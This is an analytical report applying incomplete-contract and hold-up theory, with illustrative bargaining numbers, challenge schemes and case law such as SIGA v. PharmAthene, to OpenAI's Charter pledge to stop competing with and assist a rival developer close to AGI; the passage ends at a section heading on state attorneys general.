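# Incomplete contracts and hold-up in pledges by AI developers to merge with or assist rivals

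## The promise to stop competing and assist, and the economics used to examine it

In 2018 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published the OpenAI Charter, a short statement of the principles it intended to follow. In it, OpenAI made a promise that is unusual for a company. If a rival that took safety seriously came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would stop competing with that rival and help it. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". People who write about AI policy call this passage the stop-and-assist clause or the merge-and-assist clause, though the word "merge" does not appear in it.

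OpenAI's promise leaves most of its terms for later. Since the 1970s, economists have studied such agreements as incomplete contracts, meaning contracts that do not settle what each party must do in every situation that matters. They worry about what happens when an unsettled situation arises and one side badly needs the other. They wrote about coal mines and printing presses, but little has been published on what their results imply for AI developers. Applying their theory to OpenAI's promise is an inference that none of them has endorsed.

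### The wording of the clause

If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The reason it gives is that late-stage AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". Two evenly matched developers each have a reason to cut testing short, since the one that pauses may lose. If one leaves the race, the other can slow down without losing to it. OpenAI leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements", but suggests that the promise might typically take effect when the rival has "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

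In this report, the pledger is the developer that made the promise, and the leader is the rival that is closer to AGI and would receive the help. The trigger is the event that makes the pledge fall due. The deferred terms are the price, scope, control and duration of the help, which the two firms would agree on only after the trigger. Economists call the time before such an event ex ante and the time after it ex post.

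The pledger can stop competing on its own by halting its training runs, but it can assist only if the leader accepts the help and lets the pledger's people in. Someone also has to decide who pays and who gives the orders. Assisting therefore requires a bargain, and OpenAI has said almost nothing about what the terms would be.

Two other lines in the Charter are relevant to the bargain. OpenAI writes that it would regard its mission as fulfilled "if our work aids others to achieve this outcome", so handing over the lead need not count as a defeat. It also writes that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AGI turns out. A pledger that stays at the cutting edge will probably reach the trigger as a strong competitor that has already spent a great deal of money, and it will be able to offer the leader substantial help or threaten it with serious competition.

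OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later described the clause, along with the cap on shareholders' returns, as one of the ways the company had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. Economists have tools for checking claims about incentives.

It is harder to say whether the company still stands by the promise. The Charter, including the clause, was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026, and according to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast episode on the company's restructuring, it remains binding. But OpenAI has moved away from it in newer statements. In April, Altman (2026) set out five principles for the company in *Our principles* and did not repeat the clause, as Desmarais (2026) pointed out at the time in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, does expect periods of collaboration with "other AGI efforts" until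 the parties have solved serious safety problems, but this is weaker than ceasing to compete. On 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that, from a commercial perspective, competition "drives progress" and helps prevent a concentration of power. The 2018 clause rests on the fear that competition at the last stage would do harm. A company can hold both views, since competition may be healthy for years and dangerous for the final few months, but nobody at OpenAI has said publicly when that change would occur.

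### Contracts with gaps in them

*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) gives the standard example. A company builds a power plant beside a coal mine to burn the mine's coal, and the boiler works badly if the coal is impure. Before construction, many different impurities might turn up, and a contract that covered each of them would be impractically long. Once the plant is running, the two firms can see which impurity matters, such as too much ash, and could easily agree in writing on what to do about it. But by then the plant has already been built beside this particular mine.

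The plant is a relationship-specific investment, meaning that it is worth more inside this relationship than outside it. If the contract does not mention ash, the mine's owner can ask for extra money to dig in a cleaner seam, and the power company has good reason to pay because it cannot move its plant. Economists call it hold-up when one party uses another's sunk investment or urgent need to extract better terms.

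Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, showed how to measure what is at risk. They imagine a printer who installs a press for a publisher at a rent of $5,500 a day. The press has fixed costs of $4,000 a day and costs $1,500 a day to run, so the printer just breaks even. The next-best customer at the same location would pay at most $3,500 a day, and moving the press elsewhere would bring in the equivalent of $1,000 a day. Once the press is installed, the publisher can claim that business is bad and push the rent down to just above $3,500, and the printer still does best by accepting. The publisher can take the $2,000 difference only because the printer has already invested.

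The printer can also threaten the newspaper. A newspaper that must print tonight has no other press available, so the printer can invent a breakdown and ask for more money. Klein and colleagues add that a legally watertight contract only partly solves the problem, because a party can still extract money by threatening delay while the lawyers argue. This point probably applies to AGI better than anything else in their paper. If the trigger means success within about two years, a few months of haggling would use up much of the time that the pledge was supposed to free for safety work.

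Fear of hold-up also causes losses before any hold-up occurs. Klein and colleagues expect firms to pay for standby equipment they would not otherwise want, and to make fewer investments that lock them in. They credit the term "hold up" to the economist Victor Goldberg and much of the groundwork to Oliver Williamson, whose *Transaction-Cost Economics* (1979) became one of the field's founding papers. Where assets are highly specific, Klein and colleagues favoured common ownership, with the publisher buying the press.

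Grossman and Hart questioned why a merger would end the quarrelling. If the power company buys the mine, the mine's former owner becomes an employee, who can be just as self-interested as an owner. And if merging always helped, there would be no limit to the size of firms. They therefore looked at what ownership transfers. A contract assigns some specific rights, and whoever owns the asset holds all the others, which Grossman and Hart call the residual rights of control. If the power company owns the mine, it can order the miners to dig where the ash is low. If the mining company owns the power plant, it can have the boiler altered to take dirty coal. Neither order has to be in a contract. But one side gains control only if the other loses it, and the manager who loses control has less reason to invest, so a merger has drawbacks as well as benefits.

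Grossman and Hart's model has two dates. At the first, the firms can agree only on who owns what, and each manager then invests. At the second, the managers see how things have turned out and can bargain freely over what to do. Grossman and Hart assume that this bargaining costs nothing and that both managers know the same facts, so the firms always end up using their assets efficiently. Ownership then affects only how the managers divide the gains. But each manager foresees that division when investing, and so puts half the weight on what would happen if bargaining failed, even though in the model it never does. All of the waste in the model comes from this distortion of the earlier investment.

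Both assumptions are generous when the parties are AI developers. Rival laboratories guard their results, so neither would know for certain how close the other was. Grossman and Hart note that costly renegotiation would also cause inefficiency after the fact. Their model is therefore something like a best case for the clause, in which the bargaining after the trigger goes smoothly and trouble arises only from how the two firms prepare for it.

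The distinction between observable and verifiable information also matters for the trigger. Information is observable if the parties can see it, and verifiable if they can also prove it to a court or an arbitrator. Rubinstein and Wolinsky, in a 1992 paper on renegotiation-proof contracts, believed that Grossman and Hart were the first to separate the two. In the model, each manager can see how well the other has invested, but no judge could confirm it, so no contract can depend on it. Researchers at two AI laboratories might likewise agree that one of them has a better-than-even chance of success without being able to prove it to an outsider.

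Oliver Hart and John Moore extended the idea in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (1988), which dealt with a buyer and a seller who know from the start that they may rewrite their contract once the facts are in. Their 1990 paper, *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, then defined ownership solely as the power to keep other people away from an asset. The owner of a machine decides who may work on it, so people who need the machine to do productive work will tend to act in the owner's interest, whatever their contracts say. Hart and Moore did not apply this to AI, but the parallel is fairly direct. A researcher whose skill is training very large models can do little without a very large cluster of computers, so whoever controls access to the cluster has some hold over the researcher.

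In a Nobel lecture, Williamson distinguished the property rights theory of Grossman, Hart and Moore, which is mostly about getting incentives right beforehand, from his own transaction cost economics, which is mostly about how the parties govern their dealings afterwards. Examining the clause requires both theories, because the prospect of a trigger may change how laboratories behave for years before it happens, and after the trigger somebody has to run a joint effort between two former rivals with hardly any agreed rules.

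When OpenAI made the pledge in 2018, nobody could have listed the possible leaders or said whether the useful help would be computing power, staff, safety research or staying out of the way. Grossman and Hart would expect sensible people to leave such things open when there are too many possible futures to plan for. But they advise settling who decides when the contract does not cover a situation, and OpenAI's clause does not do that either.

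### A numerical example

The following figures illustrate the bargain and are not forecasts. Suppose the condition that triggers the pledge has been met. If both firms keep racing, the leader can expect to make $60 billion and the pledger $20 billion, while everyone else (the outsiders) can expect to lose $50 billion through accidents, misuse and other effects of hurried work. If the pledger stops and assists the leader, the two firms together can expect to make $100 billion, and the outsiders can expect to lose only $10 billion.

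What each firm gets if the talks fail is its disagreement payoff: 60 for the leader and 20 for the pledger, or 80 between them. An agreement brings them 100. The difference of 20 is the surplus, and neither firm can have any of it without the other's consent. The usual assumption is that they split it equally, so that each receives its disagreement payoff plus half the surplus:

leader: 60 + ½ × 20 = 70

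pledger: 20 + ½ × 20 = 30

This is the Nash bargaining solution, named after John Nash, for the case in which the firms can pay each other money. It is the division that maximizes the product of the two firms' gains. If the leader takes x out of the 100, its gain is x − 60 and the pledger's is (100 − x) − 20, or 80 − x. The product (x − 60)(80 − x) is greatest at x = 70, where it is 10 × 10 = 100. At x = 75 it would be 15 × 5 = 75, and at x = 80, with the pledger no better off than in the race, it would be zero. The firms therefore split the gain from agreeing equally, and their totals differ by as much as their fallbacks do. Grossman and Hart use the same rule for simplicity, and say that their results would hold under many other ways of dividing the surplus.

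| Expected payoff, in billions of dollars (illustrative) | Both race on | Pledger stops and assists | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 60 | 70 | +10 |
| Pledger | 20 | 30 | +10 |
| The two firms together | 80 | 100 | +20 |
| Outsiders | −50 | −10 | +40 |
| Society as a whole | 30 | 90 | +60 |

If the leader collects all the revenue from the finished system, the pledger has to receive its 30 billion dollars as a payment or as shares in the leader worth that much. On these numbers, the promise to assist is a sale. That isn't improper, but most readers of the Charter probably don't picture a sale.

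Society gains 60 from the agreement, but 40 of that goes to people who are not party to it. The firms have no commercial reason to count that 40 when they bargain. The example assumes both firms care only about their own payoffs. This may be unfair to a company that declares a primary fiduciary duty to humanity in its Charter, but it is the prudent assumption for testing whether a promise would hold under pressure.

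The outsiders' loss of 10 is also the easiest figure to dispute. Anyone who thinks rivalry protects the public, as Altman and Brockman suggest, would expect a combined developer to charge more and answer to fewer people, and so would estimate a larger loss. The agreement benefits society as long as that loss is below 70. Above 70, the two firms would still gain 20 by agreeing, but society would be better off if they raced.

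Three questions follow from the table. First, would the two firms rewrite the pledge? Once the trigger arrives, they can replace any advance arrangement with one they both prefer, without asking the outsiders. Second, who gains power at the trigger, when one firm is in a hurry and the other has publicly promised to stop? The split of 70 and 30 depends entirely on what each firm could expect if the talks broke down. Third, what advance allocation of control would make the promise credible? Nobody can list the right terms years ahead, so the most that anyone can settle early may be who gets to decide and what event transfers that right.

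## What the promise leaves open

OpenAI's clause does not fully specify what triggers it, what kind of rival qualifies for help, or the terms of that help. These gaps have different causes, and fixing one may not help with the others.

Economists usually explain gaps in contracts by transaction costs, meaning the trouble and expense of making and enforcing an agreement. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, name three. The parties may be unable to foresee an event. They may foresee it but find it too expensive to describe every form it could take. Or they may describe it but be unable to enforce the terms, for instance because nobody can prove the facts in court.

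Drafters also leave gaps in three ways, and OpenAI's two-sentence pledge contains all of them. A vague term, such as a promise to pay a "fair" price, covers a situation without settling it. A deferred term openly leaves the matter to a later agreement. Sometimes the drafter writes nothing about the matter.

### Trigger, beneficiary and terms

OpenAI foresaw the event that would trigger its pledge. It first says the pledge applies if a rival "comes close" to building AGI, which is vague. It then gives a more exact condition, a better-than-even chance of success within two years, but only as an example of what a typical trigger "might be". A rival that met this condition therefore could not insist that the pledge had taken effect.

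A probability is also very hard to prove, even after the outcome is known. A rival that builds AGI eighteen months later may have had only a 30% chance at the start, and one that fails may have had a 70% chance. A court could check a forecaster's record over hundreds of predictions, but the pledge depends on a single prediction. So the parties can describe the trigger but cannot verify it. The arrival of AGI would be somewhat easier to check, since a judge could compare machines and people at paid work, after deciding which work counts. OpenAI and Microsoft at one point provided for an independent panel to verify AGI, according to *OpenAI completed restructuring, freeing it to go public*, but the Charter does not name anyone to decide whether a rival is close.

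Under OpenAI's Charter, the rival it assists must be "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious". OpenAI foresaw the question of which rivals should qualify but probably could not describe the answer. The Charter does not say whose values the rival should share. Elsewhere it commits OpenAI to avoiding uses of AI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". OpenAI may have had those aims in mind, but hardly any developer would reject them. "Safety-conscious" is easier to turn into a checklist, with items such as outside testing before release, but a developer could satisfy every item and neglect whatever the list left out. A longer definition would give a court more to verify but would not necessarily cover what matters.

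OpenAI left the terms of assistance to be settled later. Nobody could have listed them in 2018, but once the promise was triggered, the two firms could describe the help quite precisely, as a set number of chips for a set number of months, or access to a particular model. Grossman and Hart's example of impure coal involves the same kind of gap. Some of the help would still be hard to prove in court, because a judge can count chips but cannot easily tell whether a researcher on loan is sharing everything they know.

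A pledge to "stop competing" could require a developer only to stop training larger models, or also to withdraw the products that pay for the training. A developer that stopped the training but kept its products would still compete with the leader for customers, staff and chips.

The Charter also does not say what happens if the leader does not want the help. It does not say whether OpenAI could start competing again if the leader falters or drops its safety practices after receiving the help, or whether OpenAI can withdraw the promise. In the 2026 principles, Altman committed to being transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", which implies that they can. That June, OpenAI (2026) described its work as guided by those five principles, which do not include the promise.

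### Four hard cases

OpenAI wrote of "a" project and of assisting "this project", which leaves open what a pledger should do if two rivals are close at once. If it joins one, it strengthens that firm against the other, and the hurried last stage that the clause was meant to prevent still happens, with two competitors instead of three. If it tries to help both, each will worry about its secrets reaching the other. It could also stop competing and help neither, which would keep half the promise. All three are defensible readings.

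A leading developer may also hide its progress because it fears theft or does not want to spur its rivals on. The developer that made the pledge then cannot know that the condition for its promise has been met, and OpenAI accepted no duty to find out. In that case the condition is neither observable nor verifiable. A firm may instead exaggerate its progress to get a competitor to stand down.

A pledger may rank behind a rival on public tests but have a stronger unreleased model. Because the clause applies only if a rival comes close "before we do", this pledger could truthfully say that its promise is not yet due. A pledger without such a model could falsely claim the same, and would have a commercial reason to do so.

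The last case is a rival whose values are in dispute. Anthropic became an example in February 2026 when, as Desmarais reported, it refused to give the US administration unfettered access to its AI for military use. The company was then labelled a supply chain risk, and OpenAI signed its own deal with the Department of War on 28 February. Some people will see the refusal as the kind of conscience the clause requires, while others will see a private company overruling an elected government. More evidence about Anthropic wouldn't settle this, because the two sides disagree about what good values are. As far as anyone can tell, the Charter leaves that judgment to OpenAI.

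### Has the trigger already occurred?

A March 2026 essay, summarised in daily.dev's *Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race*, argued that OpenAI should stop competing under the company's own stated condition. It cited Altman's predictions of AGI, which had shortened to roughly two years, and AI leaderboards that showed OpenAI's flagship GPT models behind those of Anthropic and Google. The writer used the contradiction between OpenAI's condition and its conduct to show how far founding ideals and economic incentives had diverged.

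This has some force as a criticism of the company, but it is weaker as proof that the pledge has fallen due, because Altman was predicting when AGI would arrive and the clause depends on who builds it. Suppose there is a 70% chance that somebody builds AGI within two years, made up of a 30% chance for one rival to build it first, 20% for another and 20% for OpenAI. AGI is then likely, but neither rival is likely to build it first. "Success" might instead mean building AGI within two years even if someone else has already done so. In that case several developers, including OpenAI, could each have a chance above 50%, and the dispute would be over who is ahead.

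Leaderboards are poor evidence of who will first automate most paid work, because they compare released models on set tasks, where a small lead may mean little. They also have no bearing on whether Anthropic or Google is value-aligned, which the clause requires separately.

The rankings have also changed since March. By December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was among the strongest public models, alongside Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4. A pledge tied to such rankings could take effect in spring and no longer apply by winter, and no company can hand over its researchers and computers and take them back each time the rankings change.

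### Making the parties report what a court cannot see

Maskin and Tirole argue that a pledge can depend on a fact that no court can check. Their argument is the most serious theoretical challenge to reading the clause as an incomplete contract.

Maskin and Tirole start from an oddity in models like Grossman and Hart's, where managers cannot describe the future but can work out what each investment will earn them on average. They argue that people who can work out their average payoffs don't need to describe the future. The parties can write a contract that sets how much each should end up with in each case, and fill in the physical details when they know them. The contract must also get both parties to tell the truth, and economists already had a method for that. Moore and Repullo (1988), in *Subgame Perfect Implementation*, had shown that where there is at least one private good, such as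 money, a procedure of no more than three stages can carry out almost any rule the parties might choose.

Maskin and Tirole give a simple example. A buyer will need some good, but nobody yet knows which. The contract sets a price equal to what the right good will be worth. Later the seller describes a good, and the buyer can accept it at that price or refuse it. The seller earns nothing by offering the wrong good, because the buyer will refuse it.

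The same device could fill in the terms OpenAI deferred. In the numerical example, the right help raises what the leader can collect from $60 billion to $100 billion. Suppose the firms fix a price of $39 billion in advance and let the pledger choose the package after the trigger. The leader would accept the right package, which leaves it with $61 billion instead of $60 billion, and refuse a useless one. The pledger therefore has an incentive to offer the right help, even though nobody described it beforehand.

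### A challenge scheme for the trigger

The trigger is harder to deal with. Suppose the two firms signed a contract years ago under which the pledger will stop and assist for a payment of 15 once the leader is close to AGI. The pledger could expect 20 from racing, so when the time comes it would like to deny that the leader is close. Both firms know whether it is, but no judge does. Suppose the leader can expect 60 from a race if it is close, as before, but only 30 if it is not. The pledger can expect 20 either way.

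1. The pledger reports "close" or "not close". If it reports "close", it stops and assists for 15.
2. If it reports "not close", the leader can let the report stand, and both race on, or it can challenge.
3. If the leader challenges, the pledger at once pays a fine of 10. The leader must then offer it a tenth of whatever the leader earns from the race, at a price of 4. If the pledger buys, the leader keeps the fine. If the pledger refuses, the leader also pays 10, and both fines go to an outside body such as a charity.

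The offer in the last step tests whether the pledger has been honest. A tenth of the leader's earnings is worth 6 if the leader is close and 3 if it is not, so at a price of 4 only a pledger that has lied will want to buy the share.

| After a report of "not close" (billions of dollars) | Leader is close: pledger | Leader is close: leader | Leader is not close: pledger | Leader is not close: leader |
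|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader lets it stand | 20 | 60 | 20 | 30 |
| Leader challenges, pledger buys | 12 | 68 | 9 | 41 |
| Leader challenges, pledger refuses | 10 | 50 | 10 | 20 |

Suppose the leader is close and the pledger has denied it. If challenged, the pledger gets 12 by buying and 10 by not buying, so it buys. The leader can anticipate this, so it challenges and gets 68 instead of 60. The pledger can therefore expect 12 from lying and 15 from honesty, so it reports "close".

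If the leader is not close, a challenged pledger would refuse the offer, since 10 is better than 9. A false challenge would leave the leader with 20 instead of 30, so it does not make one. With these numbers, any fine above 7 is enough. Neither firm ever pays a fine, and the court only has to check what each firm reported and bought. The figures are invented, but the steps follow the version of Moore and Repullo's scheme in Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), *Online Appendix for Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*.

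The scheme requires both parties to sign a contract, but OpenAI made its Charter promise unilaterally, to a rival that nobody could yet identify. Several leading developers could sign such a contract with one another before knowing which of them would lead, but that would be a different kind of commitment from the Charter.

A scheme of reports would also do little to fill the gap over who the beneficiary is. Maskin and Tirole admit that their result fails for facts that make no difference to what the parties later want. In one example, a worker produces a blue widget by making an effort and a red one by shirking. The parties can agree to pay for blue if they think of colour in advance, but otherwise no scheme of reports will reveal the colour afterwards, because neither party has a stake in it.

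A leader's attitude to safety could be like the colour of the widget. In the numerical example, the agreement saves outsiders 40, and neither firm receives any of that. If two possible leaders differed only in how much harm they would do to outsiders, both firms' payoffs would be the same with either leader, so no challenge scheme could make the firms reveal which one they have. Such a scheme could work if the pledger really cared about outsiders, as OpenAI says it does, but the contract would then depend on the motive it was supposed to replace.

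### Renegotiation and complexity

The most common objection is that the parties would renegotiate the contract. If the leader refuses the package at the fixed price of 39, the two firms face a race that neither wants, and they can bargain again from 60 and 20. The new bargain would give the leader 70, so it will refuse the right package at any price above 30.

Renegotiation also defeats the challenge scheme. A pledger that falsely reports "not close" and goes unchallenged can get 30 by bargaining its way out of the race, twice what it gets by telling the truth. A challenge doesn't reduce that payoff. If the pledger refuses the offer that follows, it is left with 10 and the other firm with 50. They can still agree to cancel the fines and cooperate, which is worth 100 in total. If they split the extra 40 equally, the pledger again gets 30 and the other firm gets 70.

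Maskin and Tirole reply that rational parties should be able to commit not to renegotiate, as people already do with irrevocable trusts. Two firms could register their contract publicly and carry it out before an arbitrator, or agree that whoever reveals a secret second contract collects a large penalty from the other. Fines of uncertain size would also help if the parties dislike risk, since the gamble can hurt the payer a great deal while being worth almost nothing to the recipient. Still, they call renegotiation "both important and pervasive" in practice. AGI adds a further difficulty, because the punishment that makes the pledger keep its promise is a race in which outsiders expect to lose 50 instead of 10, and it is hard to imagine a government insisting that two firms continue it.

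Two models from 1999, one by Ilya Segal and one by Hart and Moore, combine renegotiation with complexity. A buyer and a seller will want to trade one of many goods but cannot say in advance which. A contract that names one will probably name the wrong one, and they will have to bargain anyway. Maskin and Tirole cite both models among the cases where the best available contract can be no contract. Hart and Moore presented theirs, in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts*, as a rigorous basis for the idea that contracts are incomplete. Maskin and Tirole answer that even in Segal's model a fully efficient contract exists if the parties are at least slightly averse to risk and the fines can be as large as necessary. AI developers may well be averse to risk, but they cannot pay unlimited fines.

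Maskin (2002), in *On Indescribable Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, objected only to the literature's theoretical foundations, not to its findings about ownership.

### Slight doubts about what the other side knows

The scheme also assumes that each firm knows exactly what the other knows. In 2012 the economist Philippe Aghion and co-authors showed that even a slight departure from this assumption can make such a scheme fail. Suppose the leader believes it is close and expects the pledger to be honest, but the pledger reports "not close". A leader completely certain of the facts would know that the report is a lie, but one with even a small doubt would think it more likely that an honest pledger has seen different evidence. The leader may then hesitate to challenge the report, which makes it safe for the pledger to lie. Two secretive laboratories estimating the odds of an invention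 that has never existed would have far more than a small doubt.

Aghion, Fehr and colleagues tested the scheme in a laboratory in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, once with perfect information about a good's value and once with slight uncertainty. A substantial number of participants lied even when both sides knew the value exactly, and uncertainty increased the lying. An earlier version of the study, *Subgame Perfect Implementation under Perfect and Almost Perfect Information* (Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, 2014), attributed the failure under perfect information to participants' doubts about whether their trading partners would act rationally.

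### How people behave when someone fines them

Fehr, Powell and Wilkening found a different weakness in an experiment. A seller could spend 30 to make a good worth 120 to the buyer, or 120 to make one worth 260. The second gave the pair a larger total gain, 140 against 90. Both players saw the value, but the contract could depend only on what the buyer announced. The price was 70 plus three-quarters of the amount by which the announced value exceeded 100. With honest buyers, the seller would earn 70 by making the better good and 55 by making the cheaper one. A seller who suspected a lie could challenge, and the buyer then paid a fine of 250 and could buy at 5 above the announced value. If the buyer refused, the seller paid 250 too.

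In theory, every seller should have made the better good and every buyer should have told the truth. In the main experiment, sellers chose the better good in 260 of 460 cases, or 57%. Buyers then slightly understated its value 54% of the time. When buyers announced a value of 240 instead of 260, sellers challenged them only 18% of the time.

The sellers had good reason to hold back. *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening 2014), a working paper on the experiment, reports that buyers rejected 80% of the offers that followed a challenge, even though accepting would have earned them money. A buyer who had announced a value of 240 could pay 245 for something worth 260, so refusing cost the buyer 15. It cost the seller 745, because the seller lost the sale and the buyer's fine and had to pay a fine as well. Buyers will refuse if they are willing to give up about two cents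 to take a dollar from the seller who has just had them fined.

Fehr and colleagues tried to fix the scheme by lowering the price by 20 at every announced value, which gave buyers more to lose from a challenge. Small lies about the better good fell to 16%, and sellers chose that good 75% of the time. But buyers still refused 80% of the justified challenges that followed. The average pair lost 7.9 over the first five rounds, when it could have made 90 without the scheme, and made 97.9 over the next five. Given the choice, only 35% of pairs kept the scheme. With smaller fines, buyers still refused 65% of the offers that followed small lies, and only 36% of pairs kept the scheme.

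In *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021) report more encouraging results from a redesign, with high rates of truth-telling and efficiency. Both sides announce the value at the same time, and the seller pays a fine immediately if the announcements differ. The seller has therefore already paid when deciding whether to challenge, so a vengeful buyer can do less damage. The seller is also angrier and more willing to challenge. However, Fehr and colleagues prove that in some conditions both sides can settle on the same false announcement.

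The challenge scheme for the trigger is vulnerable to spiteful refusals, as the original experiment was. A pledger that refuses the offer gives up 2 and makes the leader lose 18, so it only has to be willing to give up 11 cents for each dollar the leader loses. If the leader expects a refusal, it will keep quiet, because it would get 50 by challenging and 60 by keeping quiet. Directors who answer to shareholders may be less vindictive than people in a laboratory. However, the people in the laboratory had not spent a decade competing with each other or been publicly accused of lying about how close a rival was to AGI.

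## Who could make a developer keep the promise

If OpenAI backed out once its pledge was triggered, it would face no contractual fines. Pressure to keep the promise would have to come from the threat of a lawsuit by the rival, the state officials who supervise OpenAI's nonprofit parent, or the risk to its reputation.

### A promise addressed to nobody

The lack of a named recipient would not by itself defeat a lawsuit over OpenAI's promise. In 1892 the English Court of Appeal made the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company pay Louisa Carlill the £100 it had advertised to anyone who caught influenza after using its smoke ball as directed. But the company had named an exact sum and had asked people to use the smoke ball in return. OpenAI's Charter does not specify how much help a rival would get or require anything in return. A rival might argue that it had accepted the offer by taking safety seriously,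 but it would have had other reasons to do that.

Testifying to Congress for OpenAI, Jack Clark said the Charter "governs how we as an organization approach our mission" (Clark, 2018). The testimony is some evidence that OpenAI meant what it wrote, but it did not create a contract with competitors such as Anthropic, which Clark later co-founded and which might now ask for the promised help.

American courts can sometimes enforce a promise without a contract, under a doctrine called promissory estoppel, if someone reasonably relied on the promise and would otherwise suffer an injustice. A rival would have to show that it did something because of the clause, such as turning down another partner. No developer has publicly claimed to have planned around OpenAI's help, and it would be hard to show that relying on such a vague promise was reasonable.

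The phrase "case-by-case agreements" makes OpenAI's pledge even harder to enforce, because it leaves open the price and nearly every other term. Courts have traditionally refused to enforce an agreement to agree, in which the parties leave an essential term for later. In *Joseph Martin, Jr., Delicatessen v. Schumacher* (1981), a shopkeeper had the right to renew a lease at "annual rentals to be agreed upon". The landlord asked for $900 a month, and the tenant's appraiser put the market rent at about $545. Although only the rent was in dispute, New York's highest court would not set it, because the lease gave no method for doing so.

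### SIGA v. PharmAthene

A promise to negotiate can be binding even when a promise to agree is not. The leading Delaware case is useful because OpenAI is incorporated there and the facts are close to a textbook hold-up.

SIGA Technologies owned a promising smallpox drug but lacked the money to develop it, according to Jones Day's *Delaware Update* (2013). In January 2006 it worked out a term sheet with another small company, PharmAthene, for a licence to the drug. Neither company signed it, and each page had the footer "Non Binding Terms". The companies then decided to try a merger instead, and PharmAthene lent SIGA $3 million to keep going. In both the loan agreement and the merger agreement, they promised that if the merger failed, they would negotiate a licence in good faith in accordance with the attached term sheet.

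Over the following months the drug did well in animal tests and attracted federal funding. SIGA no longer needed rescuing. It ended the merger agreement in October 2006, and when PharmAthene asked for the licence, SIGA proposed very different terms. The Delaware Supreme Court set out the change in its 2013 opinion:

| Payments from PharmAthene to SIGA | Term sheet, January 2006 | SIGA's proposal, November 2006 |
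|---|---|---|
| Upfront | $6 million | $100 million |
| On reaching development milestones | $10 million | $235 million |
| Royalties on sales | 8% to 12% | 18% to 28% |

SIGA argued that the term sheet was not binding, as its footer stated. The court agreed that the sheet alone was not a contract. But SIGA had signed two other documents that expressly required it to negotiate in good faith from that sheet, and the court held that this duty was enforceable. *Supreme Court Affirms Liability of SIGA Technologies to PharmAthene* (Delaware Litigation, 2013) explains that Delaware recognises two kinds of preliminary agreement. In a Type I agreement, the parties have settled every point and only have to write up the formal document. In a Type II agreement, such as SIGA's, they have settled the main terms and must negotiate the rest in good faith. Neither party to a Type II agreement can demand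 a final deal, but neither may abandon the talks or insist on conditions that contradict the settled terms.

To find bad faith, the court looked for a conscious wrong done for a dishonest purpose, which takes more than hard bargaining. The trial judge had found such a wrong in SIGA's attempt to escape terms it had come to regret.

The more novel part of the ruling concerned damages. According to Justia's *Siga Technologies, Inc. v. Pharmathene, Inc*, the court held that a judge may award expectation damages, which put the injured party where the finished deal would have put it, rather than only what that party spent on the failed negotiations. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Delaware Supreme Court Reaffirms That Express Obligation to Negotiate Agreement* (2013) gives two conditions: the judge must be reasonably certain that the parties would have reached an agreement but for the bad faith, and must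 be able to calculate the loss with reasonable certainty.

The courts took two more years to work out the loss. The trial judge had first given PharmAthene a share of future profits, because nobody knew how the drug would sell and he thought a lump sum too speculative. After the Supreme Court sent the case back, he changed his mind and awarded one. The Supreme Court upheld that award in December 2015, as Justia's *SIGA Technologies, Inc. v. PharmAthene* (2015) records. With interest, the judgment came to $195 million, and SIGA was by then bankrupt, according to Law360's *Del. Justices Uphold $195M Award To PharmAthene*.

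A rival developer could not yet bring a claim like PharmAthene's, because it has no term sheet and no signed document in which OpenAI accepted a duty to negotiate with it. SIGA's demand for $100 million looked like bad faith because the earlier figure was $6 million. If OpenAI asked a leading developer for a third of its shares in return for help, a judge would have no earlier figure for comparison. A judge also could not be reasonably certain that the two rivals would otherwise have agreed, because they had not discussed any terms.

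This could change quickly once the trigger arrived. If the two firms then signed a contract to negotiate in good faith, even from a two-page term sheet, either could sue the other for abandoning that contract.

Such a lawsuit would still do little to serve the clause's purpose. The courts took until nine years after SIGA broke off the merger in 2006 to finish with the case, while OpenAI's example of a trigger gives the parties about two years. Any damages would go to the injured company. In the numerical example, a leader whose talks collapsed because of the pledger's bad faith would end up with 60 instead of 70, so a court would award it about $10 billion. The outsiders would lose 40, which the court would have no reason to count.

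### Competition law

A developer might also have a legal excuse for breaking its promise. Under the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, an agreement between rivals to stop competing is usually illegal, and courts do not enforce illegal contracts.

*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI development. They based their complaint on the companies' public statements. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had written that coordinating on pace would require an antitrust waiver, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. An allegation like this may fail, but it shows how plaintiffs could use a public promise to step aside as evidence of an illegal agreement. *Sam Altman backs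 Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) adds that no European authority can grant the kind of waiver Amodei wants.

The Sherman Act's ban on restraining trade applies to agreements, so a company that decides alone to stop competing faces much less legal risk than one that arranges it with a rival. OpenAI's promise is one-sided, which makes it very hard to enforce as a contract but gives it some protection under competition law. That protection would end once the promise was triggered, because OpenAI could not assist the leading developer without agreeing terms with it. The two firms would then probably need government approval, and if OpenAI were reluctant to help, it could wait for that approval indefinitely.

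### The attorneys general

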